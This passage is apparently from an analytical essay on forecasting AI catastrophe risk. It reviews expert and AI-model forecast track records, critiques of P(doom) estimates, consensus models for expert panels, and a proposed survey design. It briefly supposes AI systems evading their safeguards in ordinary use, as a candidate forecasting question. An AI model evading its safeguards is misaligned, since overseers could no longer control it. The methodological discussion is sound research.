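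Benjamin Todd, a writer who joined LEAP in August 2025, included several of its questions.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, by end of 2026 | 3 hours (most panellists) | Reached in April 2026 |
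| Share of work tasks done with AI help by end of 2025 | 4% (most panellists) | 5.7% |

The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would not solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked AI solution to one.

Todd's list probably exaggerates the bias somewhat, because Todd chose the questions and several of them run to the end of 2026. By October, a forecast on those questions could already have proved too low but not yet too high. Neither point is enough to explain the gap between a score of 94% and a forecast of 32%, especially since the other LEAP members mostly expected less.

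Forecasters were more accurate about effects on the wider world. Most expected no large changes in economic output or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there have been none.

A different group did better on benchmarks. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, most of the 421 respondents were fairly new to AI, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that machines able to do every job would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. At the start of 2025, their median forecast for the year-end FrontierMath score was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were also close on a test of machine-learning research, but expected 62% on a cybersecurity test where the result was 82%. They underestimated the combined revenue of three leading AI companies by almost half, and gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the danger from chemical,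 biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to "high", which it did.

This survey also had two camps, respondents who expected machines that can do every job by 2030 and respondents who expected them later. The first group made bolder forecasts about benchmarks, but the two groups were about equally accurate, with the second very slightly ahead. A year of results did not show which camp to trust, even on the speed of progress.

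### Being right about speed

Even if one camp has clearly forecast benchmark results more accurately, it might not be the better judge of catastrophe. An estimate of the risk by 2050 combines at least two judgments: how likely very powerful AI is by then, and how likely a catastrophe is if it arrives. Benchmark results are mainly evidence about the first.

Suppose an alarmed expert gives a 90% chance of very powerful AI by 2050 and a 20% chance of catastrophe if it comes, for an overall risk of 18%. A sceptic gives 30% and 0.5%, for an overall risk of 0.15%. If ten benchmark questions all favour the alarmed expert, the sceptic should perhaps accept the 90%. That would raise the sceptic's estimate to 0.45%, still one-fortieth of the alarmed expert's. But the classical model would move most of the weight to the alarmed expert and bring the panel's answer close to 18%. Using it would in effect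 assume that the expert also has good judgment about whether people can control powerful AI, although none of the questions were about that.

In the 2022 tournament, too, experts and superforecasters who agreed on when powerful AI would arrive still differed in their estimates of the chance of extinction, though by less.

The choice of seed questions can also decide the result, even if the organiser doesn't mean to favour either camp. Questions about benchmarks favour people who expected fast progress, while questions about economic output and employment favour people who expected life to go on much as before.

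It would be better to score experts on questions closer to the dispute, such as whether AI systems evade their safeguards in ordinary use or how quickly companies notice and stop the evasion. But those outcomes are harder to define than a test score, and nobody knows how well skill at predicting small failures carries over to predicting very large ones.

### Forecasts by AI models

AI systems can now answer forecasting questions themselves, so they can build up long track records quickly. In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO). Four leading AI models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, each estimate the probability of various disasters, and AIRO publishes the median (Forecasting Research Institute, *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts*, 2026). The models forecast every week, search the web themselves, and give their reasons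 and main sources (Forecasting Research Institute, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, 2026).

The table compares AIRO's first results with the median LEAP expert's answers to a similar question in May and June. Both questions are about a catastrophe caused by AI that kills at least a tenth of humanity.

| By the end of | AIRO | LEAP experts |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| 2050 | 6% | 2% |
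| 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

The models disagreed with one another as well. For 2050, Claude Opus 5 gave 1.5% and GPT-6 Astra 7.5%.

The Forecasting Research Institute's case for taking these figures seriously rests on ForecastBench, its test of forecasting accuracy. In July 2026, the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems had probably caught up with the superforecasters. Good Judgment replied in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that the AI systems and the superforecasters had never answered the same questions. The superforecasters, who work with Good Judgment, answered their questions in mid-2024 under severe time pressure, and the AI systems answered later questions. ForecastBench adjusts the scores for question difficulty, so the comparison is partly an extrapolation.

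ForecastBench also includes questions from prediction markets, and gives forecasters the market price for these. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) found that by 11 August none of the 527 forecasters on the site had reliably beaten the price. A forecaster could match the best of them on these questions by copying the price. There is no comparable price for the risk of catastrophe by 2100.

It is therefore unclear whether this accuracy carries over to rare and distant events. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, accepts that AI systems now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, and argues that researchers next need to measure how fast this skill declines on other kinds. There are already two warning signs. About a year earlier, the institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions ("if X happens, how likely is Y?") than on ordinary ones.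 This matters for AIRO, which also publishes conditional forecasts. Forecasts about AI itself are also unusually poor. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, but OpenAI published its solution to one in September.

AIRO's weekly forecasts will not show which experts to trust. The models currently give a 0.01% chance of an AI catastrophe within twelve months. A year of forecasts yields 52 numbers, but the periods they cover overlap so much that a year without a catastrophe counts as roughly one test. Such a year would also be almost as likely if the true chance were 0.1%.

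The models may also be repeating what people have written. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), the psychologist Julian Kauk asked 241 language models the AI Impacts survey's question about extinction or permanent disempowerment. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. Among 1,321 AI researchers who answered the same question, the median was 5% and the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%. The models referred to surveys, experts or forecasters in 18% of their explanations. Kauk concludes that the models' answers are probably not independent judgments.

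If the models are echoing the surveys they learned from, their agreement adds little to those surveys, and a reader who took their narrow range as certainty would miss how divided the people surveyed are. It is harder to explain as an echo why more expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher risks, with 13.2% for a typical expensive model and 7.0% for a typical cheap one. Kauk notes that price is an imperfect measure of capability, and a more capable model could also be better at recalling what worried experts have written.

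### Are the numbers fit for policy?

Some critics think that no track record, whether of people or of AI systems, can justify these probabilities. Harford (2026) asked "why not just make up a number" in an October column, *The problem with P(doom)* (common shorthand for the probability of an AI disaster). The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) make the argument in detail in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They accept that people may forecast extinction as an academic exercise. But they object to governments using the results to restrict what people and companies may do, because they think a government owes everyone it restricts a justification that they could reasonably accept.

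Narayanan and Kapoor see three ways to justify a probability. The first is to count similar past events, as insurers do with car accidents, but no past event is similar enough to extinction by AI. The second is to calculate it from a theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics that links them to large ones, but no such theory exists for AI. The third is personal judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers", and the only support for it is the forecaster's record.

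Narayanan and Kapoor then argue that a track record can't show whether someone overestimates rare events. Suppose two forecasters, F and G, know the true probability of every event they forecast, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F reports them exactly. G does the same but never goes below 1%, so G reports a one-in-a-million risk as one in a hundred. F is better, but G's error affects only one event in a hundred and lowers G's score very little each time. They calculate that F would need about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of outscoring G on a logarithmic score, and about a trillion on the Brier score.

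These numbers are so large partly because F and G forecast different events, and luck therefore affects each score separately. If both answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out, and about 100,000 questions would be enough for the logarithmic score. If all the questions were about events with a true probability below 1%, about 1,000 would be enough, and around five of those events would happen. So a test could in principle detect someone who exaggerates rare risks, but it would need about a thousand well-defined questions about rare events, and accuracy on those would still have to carry over to AI.

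Narayanan and Kapoor give several reasons to suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. A weaker reason is their claim that a logarithmic score pushes unsure forecasters towards the top of their range, because the penalty for assigning zero probability to something that happens is infinite. But someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1% gets the best expected score by answering about 0.5%, which is that person's overall probability.

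They also wrote that if anyone's estimates deserve trust, it is the forecasting specialists', not the AI experts'. Results since then on the tournament's AI questions suggest the opposite, at least on the speed of progress. The same researchers recommended forecasting milestones such as benchmark scores instead of extinction, because skill at one milestone is evidence of skill at the next. That still seems right, but Todd's results show that nearly everyone can get even those forecasts badly wrong in the same direction.

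Narayanan and Kapoor's case also depends on who bears the burden of proof. They think governments should not restrict AI development, and that such restrictions would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader commenting on the essay objected that this is itself a confident prediction on the same uncertain subject. Probabilities too unreliable to support restrictions are also too unreliable to show that going without restrictions is safe. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that the burden lies with those who want to limit others' freedom. That is a defensible political principle, but it is not evidence about the size of the risk.

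Ajeya Cotra, who is in the worried camp, replied to them in May in *Science and speculation* (Cotra 2026). She came third among the 421 forecasters in the survey of 2025 progress. She disagrees strongly with them about the danger but sympathises with their standards of evidence. She compares science to a court, which excludes rumours even when they are informative, because looser rules would do more harm. If governments acted on speculative arguments, she expects they would ban vaccines sooner than regulate AI carefully.

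Strict standards cause delay. Svante Arrhenius estimated the warming effect of carbon dioxide in 1896, about eighty years before a scientific consensus formed. Cotra thinks the same caution has "a serious chance of getting us killed" in the case of AI, because the systems change faster than researchers can study them. In 2025 an experiment by METR, which tests AI systems, found that early-2025 tools made experienced programmers slightly slower. When METR tried to repeat the experiment with later tools, the design no longer worked, because participants dropped out or changed what they worked on to avoid doing their usual tasks without AI.

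She still hopes for a consensus in time, since fast progress also produces evidence quickly. Researchers could reach it through experiments and argument, and partly by seeing whose predictions come true. Checking predictions has worked best on the speed of AI progress, where the evidence has moved against the slow forecasts. On danger, the tournament questions settled so far have shown no link between forecasters' accuracy and their views on risk. The next large batch of questions will be settled in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

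## Could these methods be applied to today's AI expert panels?

Analysts can fit consensus models to answers that people have already given, so they don't have to wait until 2030 to find out whether a panel has one answer key or several. They have done this with the general public's answers about AI, but there seems to be no published study that does it for AI experts.

### Four consensuses among the public

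Gürkan and Suchow (2024), in *Exploring Public Opinion on Responsible AI*, used a version of cultural consensus theory that infers the number of answer keys from the data. They applied it to a September 2021 poll in which Morning Consult asked 2,105 American adults 62 questions about AI, answered on four-point scales. The questions included how worried people were about losing their privacy, how responsible it is to let AI direct air traffic, and whether people trust colleges to oversee the technology. The model found four consensuses, held by 1,217, 504, 218 and 166 people.

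The groups disagreed most about automating manufacturing jobs. The table shows each group's shared answer on that subject and on the most disputed item under each of four other survey headings, on a scale from 0 (most negative) to 1 (most positive).

| Item | 1,217 people | 504 people | 218 people | 166 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automating manufacturing jobs | 0.18 | 0.75 | 0.02 | 0.94 |
| Less personal interaction | 0.30 | 0.77 | 0.01 | 0.89 |
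| Smarter technology | 0.11 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 0.93 |
| Trust in colleges and universities | 0.35 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.97 |
| AI's part in threats to democracy | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.04 | 0.96 |

Every group except the most positive one was strongly concerned about the lack of transparency in AI decisions. Age, gender and place of residence explained little about who belonged to which group.

The two smallest groups are close to one end of the scale on all five items. People who hurry through a survey and tick the same end of every scale would produce this pattern, so these two consensuses may partly reflect careless answering. The group of 504 has a more distinctive profile, since its members worry about the consequences of AI but think it is well regulated and trust the bodies that oversee it.

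Two studies of experts come close to this kind of analysis. Field found his two perspectives from correlations between nine statements. He did not estimate an answer key or anyone's competence, and nine statements would be too few to do so. Two people who would agree on 70% of a long list could easily agree on anything from five to eight of nine. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes a Delphi study of AI-assisted ransomware in which researchers scored how well each expert's estimates fitted the group's. The scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. The paper warns that all the experts might be far from the true value.

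### What the existing panels lack

A consensus model needs answers to many related questions from people who have not seen one another's answers. Only the first round of the 2026 Delphi study meets the condition that people answer independently, because the experts saw the group's answers and comments in later rounds. Saeri and colleagues state that all their data are public, but an analyst would first have to check that the files keep the first-round answers separate, since the findings on the study's website, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, are pooled by risk, actor and sector.

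The table of answers also has large gaps, because experts rated only the risks they claimed to know about. A full table of 272 experts and 24 risks would have 6,528 cells, and the experts claimed expertise for 2,296 of them, or 35%. Two experts picked at random have 3.3 risks in common on average, which is far too few to judge from their severity estimates whether they think alike.

The ratings of vulnerability and responsibility are more promising because each risk has 28, 14 about actors and 14 about economic sectors. An analyst could take a single risk, such as the lack of transparency in AI systems, and treat its 28 ratings as a questionnaire answered by up to 163 experts. The only missing data would come from unfinished surveys and "don't know" answers. But only seven of the 28 ratings concern responsibility, so testing for camps on responsibility would mean combining several risks and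 again accepting gaps in the data.

The gaps are not random either. Saeri and colleagues note that experts may be especially worried about the risks they specialise in. If so, the answer key for each risk would come from the people most likely to worry about it.

Members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) answer privately, but each monthly survey has only five or six questions, so it takes about half a year to collect thirty. Many questions ask for forecasts for several dates, and someone who gives a high figure for 2027 will probably give a high one for 2030 too, so an analyst should count those forecasts as one question.

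Murphy and colleagues report that some LEAP members skip questions on which they have inside information, so the data lack answers from some of the best-informed people. The number of experts who completed the survey fell by 23% between the first wave and the second. The organisers plan to repeat some questions every year, but by then members may have read the earlier results, which would make their new answers less independent.

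The truth serum and the surprisingly popular rule need each expert to predict how the others will answer each question, which most surveys never ask for. LEAP comes close. Besides the question about scenarios for 2030, it asked what share of its experts will agree at the end of 2030 that certain weaknesses, such as made-up information, shallow reasoning and a lack of long-term memory, seriously limit the best AI systems. To use either method, the organisers would also have to ask each expert whether these weaknesses seriously limit the best systems today and what share of the panel will say they do.

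Murphy and colleagues plan to score some later questions by comparing panellists' answers with one another. They name reciprocal scoring and choice-matching as candidate methods, but used neither in the first three waves.

### Four kinds of question

The right method depends partly on whether experts disagree about facts or values, a distinction Saeri and colleagues make by separating vulnerability from responsibility. It also depends on whether, and how soon, the facts can be checked.

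| Kind of question | When the answer becomes known | Most suitable method |
|---|---|---|
| Capability milestones | Within months or years | Pooled forecasts, scored against the outcomes |
| Labels, such as the severity of a model's behaviour | Sometimes, after close investigation | Majority vote, or a Dawid–Skene model if there are many cases |
| Probability of catastrophe | Possibly never | Estimates for each camp and each scenario |
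| Responsibility | There is no outcome to check | Consensus model with several keys |

For milestones, organisers can wait and score the forecasts. In 2025, LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. A quarter gave less than 30%, and another quarter more than 81%. The solution OpenAI published in September 2026 should settle this question years before 2040. The lower quarter would then have Brier scores above 0.49 and the upper quarter scores below 0.04. A consensus model or a truth serum would add little to these scores.

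Whether these methods work for labels depends mainly on the number of cases. Suppose ten experts read reports of 200 incidents and label each AI system's behaviour as harmless, worrying or severe. If 10% of the incidents are severe, each expert sees 20 severe cases. An estimate that an expert spots 70% of them is then uncertain by about ten percentage points, which is precise enough to be useful. With 24 incidents, only two or three would be severe, and a majority vote would be safer than an error table.

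The organisers also have to define the labels well, because the model treats every disagreement between experts as an error by at least one of them. In the Delphi study, a severe financial loss was at most $10 billion and a catastrophic one at least $100 billion, so a $50 billion loss had no category. Two experts who sorted such a loss differently would both look unreliable because of this gap in the scale.

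Neither a consensus model nor meta-predictions can show which camp is right about the probability of catastrophe. But organisers can ask experts separately how likely rapid AI progress is and how likely a catastrophe is if progress is rapid. They can put the first question in terms of milestones and score those forecasts.

Cultural consensus theory fits judgments of responsibility best, because it is meant to describe what a group believes. One Delphi participant compared AI to a knife, arguing that if society blames manufacturers for stabbings, they will end up making blunt knives. Another compared AI developers to social media platforms, which the expert said should bear more responsibility for false information than the people who share it. No future event will prove either expert right, but a model with several answer keys could still describe each side's view across many cases and estimate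 how consistently its members hold it.

Some questions mix facts and values. Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a combination of an actor's obligation to deal with a risk, its capability to do so and its influence on whether the harm occurs, but asked for a single rating. A rating for cloud providers therefore combines a largely factual judgment about whether they have the skills to prevent an attack with a value judgment about whether they ought to. Separate ratings would show whether the experts disagree about the facts, the values or both.

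Severity has the same problem. The study's scale puts a million deaths and the worldwide collapse of democracy on the same level, so two experts who expect the same events can give different ratings if they disagree about whether those outcomes are equally severe.

### A survey that would meet the requirements

Suppose an institute wants to survey 150 experts on the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. It could use 45 questions.

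- Thirty concern disputed matters, such as how AI systems will behave and whether people can control them. A model needs about that many to find small camps.
- Ten are milestone questions that will be settled within two years.
- Five concern familiar risks with known frequencies, such as the chance of an earthquake of magnitude 8 or more next year.

The earthquake questions are included because a consensus model can wrongly treat a steady difference between two camps as a habit of giving high or low answers. Someone who habitually overstates probabilities should also overstate the chance of an earthquake, whereas a member of the alarmed camp should give high figures only for AI. The check is imperfect because people may use the probability scale differently when they have no data.

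The institute should write a list of who counts as an expert, invite people from it, and record how each participant joined. In LEAP's first wave, 28% of the experts who responded had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of those invited. Murphy and colleagues gave these respondents less weight, which hardly changed the main results. They could check this only because they had drawn up a list beforehand.

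A pilot would be worth the time. When six experts thought aloud while taking a draft of the Delphi survey, they found the draft's $10 billion threshold for a catastrophic financial loss too low. LEAP vetted its questions carefully but still had to drop one about AI in schools because participants read it in opposite ways.

In the main survey, all participants first answer without seeing anyone else's answers. Once their answers are locked, they predict the panel's answers as exact percentages, for example the share of experts who will put the chance of catastrophe above 5%. The institute tells them how it chose the panel, because otherwise they would also have to guess who was invited.

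Participants then estimate how likely slow, moderate and rapid AI progress are, and how likely a catastrophe is in each case. Suppose an expert gives the three scenarios 20%, 40% and 40%, and puts the chance of catastrophe at 5%, 15% and 30%. The overall chance is 0.2 × 5% + 0.4 × 15% + 0.4 × 30% = 19%. If the same expert had earlier answered 10%, the software would show the mismatch and let the expert choose which figure to change. The institute would keep both the original and revised answers.

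The analyst then fits models with one, two and three keys to the first answers and checks which reproduces the pattern in the data. The analyst should sort people into camps without using their answers about the overall chance of catastrophe or the scenarios. Otherwise the camps would differ on the main question partly because the analyst had used it to separate them. People who fit no camp well should appear in a separate column.

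The published results could look like the table below, with 60 experts in one camp and 90 in the other. For simplicity, all members of a camp give the same answers.

| | Alarmed camp | Sceptical camp | Whole panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of slow, moderate and rapid progress | 20%, 40%, 40% | 70%, 25%, 5% | 50%, 31%, 19% |
| Chance of catastrophe in each case | 5%, 15%, 30% | 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% | – |
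| Overall chance of catastrophe | 19% | 0.2% | 7.7% (mean) or 1.3% (geometric mean of odds) |
| Overall chance using the other camp's view of progress | 8.8% | 0.5% | – |

The last row shows how much of the dispute is about speed. If the sceptics adopted the alarmed camp's view of AI progress, their estimate would rise from 0.2% to 0.5%, but the alarmed camp's would still be 35 times as high. In this example, the institute would learn more by studying whether people can control powerful systems than by waiting for the milestone questions to resolve. If the two estimates had moved close together, waiting would be the better plan.

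### Costs

LEAP's median expert spends 44 minutes on five or six questions, or about eight minutes on each, partly because LEAP asks for written reasons. At that pace, 45 questions would take six hours. The institute could ask for reasons on only eight questions and allow two minutes for each of the others. With 20 minutes for the predictions and 10 for the scenarios, the survey would take about 2 hours and 50 minutes.

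LEAP pays its experts $167 per survey. At the same rate per minute, each participant would receive about $640, and the panel would cost about $95,000, excluding staff time and the pilot.

A long survey will put some people off, and busy sceptics may be the first to drop out. If the institute spreads the questions over several sittings, it should report how many members of each camp finished. A survey that needs thirty questions on one subject also has to leave out most other subjects. Saeri and colleagues kept their 24 risk categories broad because finer ones would have demanded too much of the participants.

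### How respondents could game it

Experts who want to influence policy could exaggerate their answers. In the example, if one alarmed expert answers 90% instead of 19%, the mean rises by half a percentage point. If twenty do so, it rises from 7.7% to 17%. Sceptics can lower the geometric mean of odds in the same way, and if twenty of them answer one in a million instead of 0.2%, it falls from 1.3% to 0.5%. Neither group of twenty could move its camp's median, because the other members of the camp outnumber them. This is a practical reason to publish the camps' medians beside the pooled figure.

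Respondents could also misreport their predictions of the panel's answers, for example if the surprisingly popular answer decided the result. The institute can remove most of this temptation by announcing beforehand that the predictions will not affect the published estimates. It would use them only to see how well the camps know each other's views and to pay people for accuracy. Murphy and colleagues point out that large prizes for the best forecasters can encourage people to give more extreme answers than they believe. Small payments in proportion to each person's score avoid this.

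A camp could try to grow by recommending people who share its views. LEAP invited 172 people whom other participants had recommended, and the Delphi study also took nominations. The institute could accept recommended people but publish the results with and without them.

Participants may also let a chatbot fill in the survey. LEAP excludes people who average under 15 minutes per survey and write fewer than ten words per explanation, which removed two experts and 35 members of the public in its first three waves. A chatbot can easily write enough to avoid exclusion. If many participants used one, the panel might look more united than it is. Pothugunta and Lalor found that language models' answers followed a single pattern more closely than people's did in ten of twelve subject areas in the more ethnically mixed countries, and in eight of twelve in the others. A consensus model would then overrate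 participants who used a chatbot, as it overrated the three experts who relied on one book.

The survey would be harder to repeat than to run once, because participants could look up the published shares instead of predicting them. The institute could ask people for their own answers to the same questions every year to see whether the camps are shifting, but it would need new questions each time for the predictions.
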